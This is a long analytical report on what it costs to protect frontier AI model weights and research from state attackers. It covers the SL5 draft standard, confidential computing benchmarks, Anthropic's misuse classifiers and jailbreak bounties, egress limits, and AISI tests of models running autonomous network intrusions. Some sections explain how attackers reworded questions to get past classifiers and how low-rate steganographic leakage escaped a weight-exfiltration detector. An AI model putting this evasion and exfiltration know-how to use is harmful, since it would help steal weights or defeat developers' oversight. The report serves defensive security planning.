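RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible", meaning that no company could buy or assemble it at the time. It believed that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice, so engineers still had to develop several of the SL5 measures. RAND expected that some of this work could take years, but it deliberately left out solutions that needed novel research or might not work.

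The most important missing part was a way to serve customers without exposing the weights. Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that use secret keys without releasing them. RAND proposed a version that would hold a whole model and answer queries but could not output the weights. RAND knew of no such device, and it listed unanswered questions about how many could work together and how much researchers could adjust a model inside one. A model that doesn't serve the public can stay on a completely isolated network, which doesn't require such a device.

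Anthropic cites RAND's verdict on SL5 in its case for not committing alone to stronger safeguards. That verdict could justify declining to commit to SL4 only if SL4 also depended on something a company could not obtain. One SL4 requirement may fit that description. It is an audit of the source code in all device hardware, which a developer can't carry out unless the chip maker cooperates. RAND named network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. This was not ready for production use on AI chips in 2024, but RAND asked for it only "when available". These details would support a claim that full SL4 depends partly on suppliers, but they wouldn't justify declining to commit to the other SL4 measures or to a timetable for the missing ones.

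### The SL5 standard, measure by measure

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, published a first draft of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to let frontier developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

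RAND's version of SL5 covers only the theft of weights. The task force's version is also meant to prevent tampering and sabotage and to protect valuable research. Some of the costs below come from these wider aims.

The draft contains no prices. The entries in this table are inferences from what each measure requires.

| Measure | Money | Time | Research freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | A separate network; two encryption devices on each link between sites | Screening of all incoming data | No internet access from the network |
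| Isolated enclaves for weights | Separate systems, plus staff to test code | A wait while new code passes tests | No interactive coding on systems that hold the weights |
| Limited bandwidth | Probably little | Physical delivery of large files | Less output per experiment; possibly no training across sites |
| Secure buildings | Shielding, alarms, special doors and racks | Planning before construction starts | No wireless devices or video calls inside |
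| Vetted staff | Background checks and continuous monitoring | A wait for clearance, then repeat checks every 13 to 18 months | Limits on travel, outside work and later jobs for some staff |
| Secure AI chips | Design work by suppliers, and testing | Years | Only approved code runs |

The air gap's biggest commercial cost is that customers can't reach a model on the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they designed SL5 mainly for a company close to automating AI research. They expect such a company's best model to be worth more inside the company than on sale. The air gap would cost a developer much more if it adopted SL5 earlier, because it would have to keep its best model off the market. It could avoid that only by selling access to a less protected copy, which a state could steal instead.

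Researchers would still need outside data, which would arrive in a separate staging area. Software would scan it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate an AI model, and people would review suspicious items. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and say this part of the standard needs research breakthroughs. The 2026 draft is stricter on this point than RAND's list.

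The enclaves are smaller, more tightly controlled areas inside the isolated network. Training, running and fine-tuning a protected model all happen there, as does any interpretability work that needs the weights. Researchers normally explore a model by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying something else. Inside an enclave, they would have to get each piece of code tested and cryptographically signed before running it. Elsewhere on the isolated network, people and AI models could run new experiments more freely in confined environments. The burden would therefore probably fall most heavily on interpretability researchers.

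Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so that copying out the weights would take too long even if every other defence failed. This method relies on models being much larger than the output people need from them. The task force has not set the limit. It suggests saving bandwidth by, for instance, removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. Researchers would then have to study that reasoning inside the enclave.

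For buildings, the draft adapts US rules for rooms where staff handle highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, radio shielding blocks stray signals, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. A company would need to include much of this in the original design. Most of the cost is in construction, but staff would also have to work without phones, wireless equipment and video meetings while inside.

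Each job has one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A developer therefore needs enough people at that level before it can run the facility. The task force has not settled how to vet foreign citizens to the same standard, or how far laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring it wants. Both issues could restrict whom a company can hire for its most sensitive research.

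AI chips would have to block the computer they are plugged into from reading their memory, encrypt data passing between them, resist tampering and run only signed code. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. For example, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the main processor, and commercial chip makers don't design for physical attacks. Manufacturers have to add such features before they finalise a chip, so a developer that waits until it needs them cannot avoid the delay by spending more.

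### Why physical media could rule out training across several sites

Under the draft, an enclave has to fit inside one facility and can't connect to another enclave over a network. Staff have to carry any transfer above the bandwidth limit on encrypted physical media.

When several sites train one model together, each works on different data and calculates corrections to the weights. The sites then combine their corrections to keep their copies of the model in sync. A full set of corrections contains a number for every weight, so it is roughly as big as the model. A connection fast enough to exchange these sets regularly would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

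Under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, sending out one full set of corrections for a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. Compression could shorten this, but a training run needs many such exchanges.

Physical drives can hold terabytes, but delivering them is slow. In conventional training, the machines combine their corrections after every step, whereas one delivery a day would allow only 90 exchanges in a 90-day run. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily deliveries as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. If no such method works, a developer would need a single facility with enough chips and electricity for the whole run.

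The task force's main open questions include whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand state attackers. If engineers found that they could, the restriction could be relaxed and SL5 might burden researchers much less. The task force doesn't yet know whether even several encryption devices in a row would be enough.

### Why protecting know-how restricts researchers more

A bandwidth limit protects model weights because the file is enormous, but it does little for research ideas, which can be very short. Participants in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most language models, could leak in an overheard phone call. To protect ideas like that, a company has to control which employees know them and whom those employees talk to.

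The workshop contributed to a list of 44 ways in which ideas can leak. Participants thought routes that exploit people and poor procedures were highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. For example, staff can accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. At the two highest levels of protection, a company might restrict researchers' travel and communication and split them into groups that each know only part of the work. These restrictions would interfere with research, because many people on a team often need access to a new training method to try it and improve it.

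Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two levels would impose a minimal burden, and that a developer could adopt the third and still be recognisable as a company. A developer could also compartmentalise only the ideas likely to matter for years and accept the risk of losing those that give it an advantage for only a few weeks. To do this, it would have to tell them apart in time.

Guarding ideas also has a different benefit from guarding weights, because a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one working model. Most such methods are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train models, such as a state or a rival company, though a criminal could still sell one to them.

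Thiergart and colleagues include research ideas among the things SL5 should protect, but their building requirements depend on whether a developer wants to protect those ideas as well as its model weights. Anyone who argues that SL5 would slow research should therefore say which version they mean.

### Government help as a technical requirement

Some parts of SL5 depend on things that governments control. Private companies can check job candidates only through sources the law allows. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these checks are enough to catch a foreign intelligence service's recruit, and think companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. The strongest US encryption devices and a programme of trusted chip factories are available only to the government and its contractors. A company can certify its own secure building, but the task force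 is unsure how much that certificate would be worth.

In his proposal for IFP, Sella Nevo, the first-named author of RAND's study, adds that the US government hasn't shared some of its technology for detecting hardware tampering, and that commercial testers can't reproduce the methods of advanced state attackers. He wants American intelligence and military agencies to attack AI companies' systems in quarterly exercises.

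One company with a government contract could get the vetting, encryption devices and testers that SL5 requires, even if its rivals didn't adopt SL5. Chips are a partial exception, because a manufacturer is more likely to redesign a product for several large customers than for one. The engineering evidence therefore supports the claim that a developer needs outside help to reach SL5, but it doesn't show that every developer has to take part.

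SL4 requires less government help. At that level, RAND wants companies to have support from counterintelligence agencies "if possible", and otherwise describes measures developers can take with suppliers and private specialists.

### What secure facilities would cost

Nevo gives the only broad cost estimate in these assessments. He proposes that the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy lead the construction of full-scale SL5 data centres, which he says would require "tens of billions in funding". The government would own the data centres and operate them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. He doesn't say how many facilities this would pay for, how much computing power they would have or how much of the money would be spent on security.

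Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects that year (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). If "tens of billions" means $20 billion to $90 billion, it equals about 3 to 12 per cent of that sum. The four companies could evidently raise that much between them, especially over several years, but an individual AI developer might not be able to afford it alone. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four, and smaller developers have far less to spend.

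The extra cost of security is what a developer spends beyond the cost of an ordinary data centre with the same computing power. It doesn't include the whole construction budget, because the developer needs chips, electricity, cooling and a building whether or not it expects an attack by a state. The extra cost depends heavily on whether the secure facility does useful work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a secure data centre costs $40 billion and an equivalent ordinary one costs $35 billion. Security adds $5 billion if the secure one replaces the ordinary one, but the full $40 billion if the company builds both and leaves the secure one idle.

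The construction budget could also underestimate the total cost. It may leave out redesigned chips, rewritten software and staff vetting, and it doesn't measure slower research or lost sales. It provides no information about the cost of SL4. RAND's staffing numbers are more useful for that, though they cover only part of the cost.

### Developing the tools before switching them on

Nevo accepts that security can slow AI development, but he recommends that the United States first develop the technology and facilities for SL5 without necessarily using all of them. He argues that creating this option "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". Companies or government agencies could then deploy the tools if AI became important enough to national security.

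Much of the work can be done without disrupting AI research. For example, government laboratories can study safer chips or write tools that check software. Nevo also suggests starting with small prototype facilities that would run finished models but not train large ones. These could test the equipment, train staff and, in an emergency, house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. They would also let engineers measure costs they can now only estimate.

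Keeping the option of protection against states costs money even if nobody uses it. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to start preparing buildings, chips and staff years ahead, because six months would not be enough time to do it from nothing. Some of the engineers would have to come from other projects. An idle secure facility is also expensive, though a developer could use it for ordinary work in the meantime.

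Research would slow down when a developer switched the measures on. According to the task force, that would most likely be when the company was close to automating AI research, and a delay of a few months could matter more then than at any earlier time. Executives might put off the decision for that reason, and a state could steal the weights while they waited. Early preparation weakens the argument that research would have to slow down now, but developers would still have to choose between speed and security later.

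### The people behind the estimates

Many of the people who made these judgements have an interest in the result. Nearly half of RAND's interviewees worked for companies that would have to pay for the measures and work under them. These interviewees know the systems best but may overestimate how disruptive the measures would be. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but also executives of companies that sell secure computing services, who could profit from strict requirements. The task force exists to make SL5 achievable, so it was unlikely to conclude that the goal was hopeless.

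The assessments also share contributors. Nevo is an author of both RAND studies and the IFP proposal, and RAND and the SL5 standard both thank Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables. Agreement among these documents, for instance that SL5 will probably require government help, should therefore count for less than agreement among independent teams.

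## Measured costs of individual safeguards

RAND and the SL5 Task Force give almost no prices for the measures they list, but researchers have measured the effects of a few safeguards by running the same system with and without them. The best tested are confidential computing, which protects a model while it runs, and the classifiers that block dangerous requests. For egress limits, researchers can calculate how long a cap would delay a thief, but this calculation doesn't measure the burden on the people working behind the cap.

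### How confidential computing works

A company can encrypt model weights in storage and on the network, but chips normally need them unencrypted to run the model. Anyone who controls the machine can then copy them, including a cloud provider's administrator or an intruder with the same access. Confidential computing uses features built into the chips to prevent this.

The main processor runs the model's software in a sealed virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the rest of the computer never receives. The AI chips start in a protected mode that encrypts all data passing between them and the processor. The hardware also signs a record of the software it has loaded. The owner of the weights can check this record against the manufacturer's keys before sending the weights, a step called attestation.

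RAND called for confidential computing at SL4 once it became available on AI chips, and Nvidia's H100, B200 and B300 chips now offer it. Confidential computing defends against attacks through the machine that hosts the model, but it doesn't stop an employee with permission to use the weights or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software inside the sealed area.

The protection slows the movement of data far more than it slows calculation. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a protected B300 multiplied large tables of numbers, the main work in running a language model, at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but received data from the processor at only a fifth of the normal rate. The slowdown therefore depends on how much data a task moves and how often.

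### Benchmarks on recent AI chips

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested one machine with eight B200 chips. Each pair of runs used the same chips, disks and model, and differed only in whether confidential computing was on. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a single H100 in Google's cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also used one H100, but swapped different models in and out of memory.

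The table compares each protected system with the same system unprotected.

| Chips | Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four B200s | Long answers from a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 1.5% less output |
| Eight B200s | The same | About 3% less output |
| Eight B200s | The same model, short answers | 14% less output |
| One B200 | An 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% less output |
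| One B200 | A 72-billion-parameter model, patched software | Usually about 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| B300 | Various models, standard software | 13–27% less output |
| One H100 | Models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15% and 17% less output |
| One H100 | Swapping models in and out of memory | About 31–41% less output |
| Eight B200s | Training at 16-bit precision | 11–13% more time |
| Eight B200s | Training at 8-bit precision | 24% more time |

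Some of the H100 losses look larger in the original papers because they are calculated as a share of the protected system's output, not the unprotected system's. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent on this basis. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that the unprotected system produced 45 to 70 per cent more, which means that protection reduced output by 31 to 41 per cent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a smaller H100 loss of 4 to 8 per cent, which shrank as the chip handled longer inputs and more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200.

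Much of this spread comes from software written for unprotected chips. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. A widely used serving program, vLLM, sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a batch.

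Another delay occurs when serving software copies each result back to the processor. Normally the chip starts the next step during the copy, but under confidential computing it sits idle until the copy finishes. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate part of the program, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds and matched the unprotected system's speed. Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the lost speed on a B300 by changing one setting, and up to 92 per cent in busy conditions with a 30-line patch. They ran most of their tests only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

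Encrypting traffic between chips reduced its speed by roughly 10 to 18 per cent, and patches cannot remove this slowdown. While the model processes a prompt, computation has to wait for most of that traffic, so the overall slowdown is largest when the answer is short.

For a large developer, the difference between tuned and standard software could amount to billions of dollars a year. If a developer spent $10 billion a year (an invented figure) on computing for customers, and its costs rose in line with the number of chips, making up for a 3 per cent loss of output would cost about $300 million a year. Making up for a 35 per cent loss would cost more than $5 billion.

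Faster chips could also increase the relative performance loss. Yin and Wang found that similar serving software lost about 10 per cent of its output on a slower Blackwell chip and about 26 per cent on the B300, because calculation had sped up without a matching gain in protected transfers. A newer hardware standard would let devices exchange encrypted data directly, but the machine Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

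### The uncertain cost of protected training

Protection slows training more because the chips constantly exchange corrections to the weights. It lengthened a training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 11 to 13 per cent for 16-bit training, at which a 90-day run would take 100 to 102 days. A developer with spare chips could avoid the delay by using them.

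That projection assumes that the overhead stays the same across many machines, which it may not. Frontier training runs use thousands of chips spread across many machines, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine. They note that confidential computing blocks the direct path from an AI chip to the network, so data for another machine has to go through the processors at both ends. This could make large training runs much slower than the single-machine figures suggest.

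An earlier paper, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), estimated that training on four protected chips would take 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for one model. Larger, less frequent transfers reduced that worst case to about three times as long. Nvidia had not released the drivers needed for a real test, so Lee and colleagues imitated the protection with their own encryption software. They also used different models and divided the work between chips differently, so the drop to the later figure of 11 to 13 per cent doesn't measure progress, but it does show how unreliable an estimate of the slowdown can be when the finished product isn't available to test.

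Confidential computing also hinders innovation in a way these percentages don't measure. It disables the tools engineers use to see how long each operation on the chip takes, because the timings could reveal protected data. To make a model run faster, engineers have to rely on coarser measurements or do that work on an unprotected machine.

None of these benchmarks shows that the protection would keep out a state attacker. Asad and Grunseid assume that it works and measure only its overhead. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off. Yin and Wang found that a customer sharing a B300 system could not fully verify the software that controls the links between its chips. Commercial interests may also matter. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and Yin and Wang for Phala, companies that stand to gain if customers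 believe confidential computing adds little overhead.

### What misuse classifiers cost in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes the original system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its successor.

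The best-known results from 2025 come from two different versions. Human attackers spent thousands of hours trying to break a prototype that was too strict for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues measured the low running costs on a revised version, which they tested only automatically.

| | Prototype (2025 study) | Revised version (2025 study) | Successor (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing | More than the revised version | 23.7% | About 1% |
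| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Attacks by people | More than 3,000 hours; best estimate 4,720 | None in the original study | About 1,736 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Blocked 95% of automated attacks, against 14% without classifiers | One serious weakness; no universal jailbreak |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system uses 3.5 per cent as much compute as the old one, a roughly 29-fold reduction. Their headline figure of 40-fold compares the new system with an intermediate design that used 50 per cent more compute than the old system. The 1 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The 23.7 per cent figure has a different baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a 29-fold reduction from it would give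 a similar result, about 0.8 per cent.

Most of the saving comes from reusing computation the model has already done. As the model writes, it produces internal numbers, which an inexpensive detector called a probe can check for signs of dangerous content. The probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, which looks at the question and answer together. The old system ran separate classifiers on all questions and answers.

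The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The older figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the original study, says the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals on real traffic, their version of the old system refused 0.073 per cent of requests, so the new one reduced refusals by about a third. Both rates are very low for the average user. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals of chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe used on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests. Scientists are therefore probably refused more often than other users.

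The new system also appears harder to break, although people spent fewer hours attacking it. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses, including four universal jailbreaks, in 695,000 attempts on the old system, and one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so the difference could partly be luck.

### Whether the classifier tests included state-level attackers

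Neither study reports a test by attackers using a state's resources. Anthropic recruited academics, experienced testers and motivated newcomers to test the prototype through HackerOne, which runs security contests. About 183 people actively participated, and a successful jailbreak could earn up to $15,000. The programme for the 2026 system offered up to $35,000. British and American government institutes also tested versions of the newer classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues do not give separate results for them.

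The 1,736 hours spent on the 2026 system are about one year's work for one person, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. RAND's OC4 class, which covers standard state operations, assumes 100 people working for a year. RAND designed that scale for theft, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a state could put about a hundred times as much effort into breaking the classifiers. More effort did make a difference against an intermediate version of the system. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial work and automated tools, whereas the paid participants had found none that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question.

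The tests also measure what an amateur would need. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert needs reliable answers to many questions and often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. A state's weapons scientists might need help with only one or two hard steps and could check the answers themselves. They could also phrase their questions as ordinary research, much as the most successful attackers of the prototype reworded dangerous questions to sound harmless.

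Anthropic says the standard that led it to develop these classifiers mainly covers people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". The 1 per cent figure is good evidence that classifiers against such people are cheap to run. Stopping state experts might require better checks on who customers are, or much stricter thresholds, which would block more legitimate scientists. The studies give no cost for either measure.

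### How egress limits delay a thief

An egress limit works because a model is far larger than the output people need from it. Even an intruder who controls every computer in the enclave has to send the stolen file through a narrow connection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining speed limits with quotas and fixed output formats, and names Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits.

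The minimum time needed to steal a model is its file size divided by the permitted transfer speed, assuming the thief can use the whole connection without interruption. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has a file size of 2 terabytes.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days |
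| 50 gigabytes a month, RAND's SL5 limit | 40 months |

A thief could shorten these times by compressing the model. Storing each number in a quarter of the space would reduce 231 days to about 58, though the copy would probably work less well. Legitimate traffic would lengthen the theft by using some of the connection's capacity. A long delay is valuable mainly if the developer uses it to find the intruder, or if the model is outdated by the time the thief has all of it.

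A research enclave can work with a low cap on outgoing data if most of its output is text and charts. If 200 researchers each took out 10 megabytes a day, the total would be 2 gigabytes a day, an average of about 23 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model would take 1,000 days to copy.

Some research needs far more data, however. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. An interpretability researcher might want to record all of them for a million tokens, which would create 2 terabytes of data, as much as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would keep such work inside the enclave and let only the results out. How much the cap hinders these researchers depends mainly on how good the tools and computers inside the enclave are.

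### Why a public service is harder to cap

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers a public service sends its users. If 50,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, the service sends out 10 megabytes a second. A cap that allowed this traffic would also let an intruder who controlled all of it take the 2-terabyte model in 2.3 days. A cap of 100 kilobytes a second would lengthen the theft to about 230 days, but the service could then answer only 500 people at once.

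Separate caps on each server don't limit the total enough, because a large service runs copies of its model on many servers. One hundred servers capped at 100 kilobytes a second can together send out 10 megabytes a second. An intruder who controlled them all could take a different part of the model from each.

To make this traffic harder to exploit, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends allowing a server to send a message only in reply to a request, so that an intruder on the server cannot send data unprompted. The intruder would then need outside accounts to send requests and collect the replies, which gives the developer another chance to notice the intrusion.

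A developer can also check whether each answer is one the model would have produced. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a statistical test that runs after every response and keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the service operates. In experiments with four models, the test quickly detected attackers who didn't know the random numbers the server used to choose its words. Some attackers who did know them escaped detection for at least 250 responses by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

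At 0.03 bits per token, the imaginary service above would leak about 9 kilobytes a second instead of 10 megabytes. A thief would need almost seven years to copy the model, even if the test never caught the attack. But the same leak could reveal a password or a short research idea within seconds. Checking answers could therefore make the model weights on a public service much safer without a severe cap on traffic, although the developer would still have to pay for the checking.

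### The missing measurement of research speed

None of these benchmarks, developers' policies or engineering assessments compares researchers' output before and after their employer introduced compartmentalisation, two-person approval or an air gap, or compares randomly chosen teams with and without those rules. The claim that protection against states would slow research therefore lacks its most direct evidence. It could still be true, and the companies may have internal data that would support it.

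A developer could measure how a rule affects research speed by introducing it to different teams in a random order. It could then compare how long each team takes to go from an idea to a finished experiment, how many experiments it completes and how many hours it spends waiting. Comparing teams with and without the rule would help separate its effect from that of new chips or better coding tools, which could change everyone's output at the same time. The developer would also have to judge the quality of the work, because researchers who expect a delay may choose their experiments more carefully.

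Waiting could be the largest burden of a rule that requires a colleague to approve changes. If the colleague needs ten minutes to approve a change but doesn't get to it for four hours, the review costs very little in wages. But a researcher who waits that long once a day with nothing else useful to do loses half the working day, while one with several projects might lose almost nothing. Evidence from real teams would show which case is more typical.

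### Why the overheads cannot simply be added together

If confidential computing adds 3 per cent to the computing needed to serve customers and classifiers add 1 per cent, the two together would add about 4 per cent. This is a useful estimate of serving costs, but it excludes secure buildings, security staff, background checks, redesigned chips and research time.

One control can also increase the output lost to another. Confidential computing reduces output by 1 to 3 per cent only if the software is well tuned, and SL4 allows only reviewed applications to run. If a slow review kept out the patches needed for tuning for six months, a developer might lose a third of its output in the meantime. It would also have to pay engineers to write and maintain the patches, which the benchmarks don't measure.

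Approval delays, unlike computing overheads, slow short experiments proportionally more than long ones. Suppose the security team takes a day to screen an experiment's data, and approving its code and releasing its results take another day each. Those three days add little to a 90-day training run, but they make an afternoon's experiment take most of a working week. A developer that measured only its large training runs would miss this effect.

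The combined cost could also be lower than the sum of the individual costs. One secure building can house many protected systems, and the same security staff can run several controls. A strict egress limit might let a developer relax some of its monitoring inside the enclave. Engineers could measure the combined cost in a small prototype facility like the ones Nevo proposes, with researchers doing their ordinary work inside it.

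## Tests of whether weaker attackers are gaining state-level ability

A developer that leaves states out of scope saves the difference in cost between SL3 and SL4, but only while SL3 can stop crime syndicates' attacks. If AI let a syndicate attack as a state's much larger team does, a developer that still wanted to keep criminals out would need some of the measures RAND lists under SL4. The cost of stopping criminals, which developers already accept, would then include those measures, and leaving out states would save only the cost of the remaining SL4 measures.

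Weaker attackers can gain state-level ability from AI only if it can carry out long attacks with little human help, criminals can get hold of it, and it succeeds against networks that people are actively defending. The tests published in 2026 provide good evidence about long attacks and very little about defended networks.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network named The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to reach sensitive data in a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The models in the table below each had ten attempts,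 with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the table, "open" means anyone can download the model's weights.

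| Model | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 steps on average, no completions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Closed | 22 steps on average, 3 completions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 completions |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 completions |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 17 steps on average, 1 completion |

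By August, four closed models had finished the attack at least once, and the best had done so in seven of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

These results show that a model can sustain a long attack by itself, but not that it could steal from a well-run company. AISI had deliberately built a route through the network, nobody was defending it, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access.

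### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI tracks progress with a separate set of shorter exercises, each testing a particular skill. It rates each exercise by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model completes with an 80 per cent success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, equivalent to almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

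Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a similar pace. It estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

The rate is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its exercises and estimated the rest, though the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of the earlier models is left out. The larger problem is that AISI is running out of hard exercises. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

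Even twelve hours is very short compared with the operations in RAND's scale, since a hundred people work about 180,000 hours in a year. An attacker can run many copies of a model at once, but nobody has published a test of whether thousands of copies could do the work of a state's team, which has to choose targets, stay hidden and change its plans over many months.

### A hardened network with no planted route

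In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which had stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy simulation in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's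 hardened cyber range*, 2026).

At $168 a run, the $1 million budget that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate would pay for almost 6,000 runs. The syndicate would first have to get the model without its cyber safeguards, which AISI had switched off for the test.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error let the models begin further inside the network than AISI intended. Some standard Windows protections were off. Automated security software was running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that it provides no evidence that a model could evade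 a capable security team.

An outside assessment suggests that his second warning matters. Irregular, a security testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra consistently discovered and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was much better at breaking in but no better at evasion, which matters because a developer's security team has to notice an intruder before it can respond. Irregular's finding about hardened targets is hard to reconcile with AISI's result, because the two testers may have meant different things by "hardened".

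### How soon criminals could have the same models

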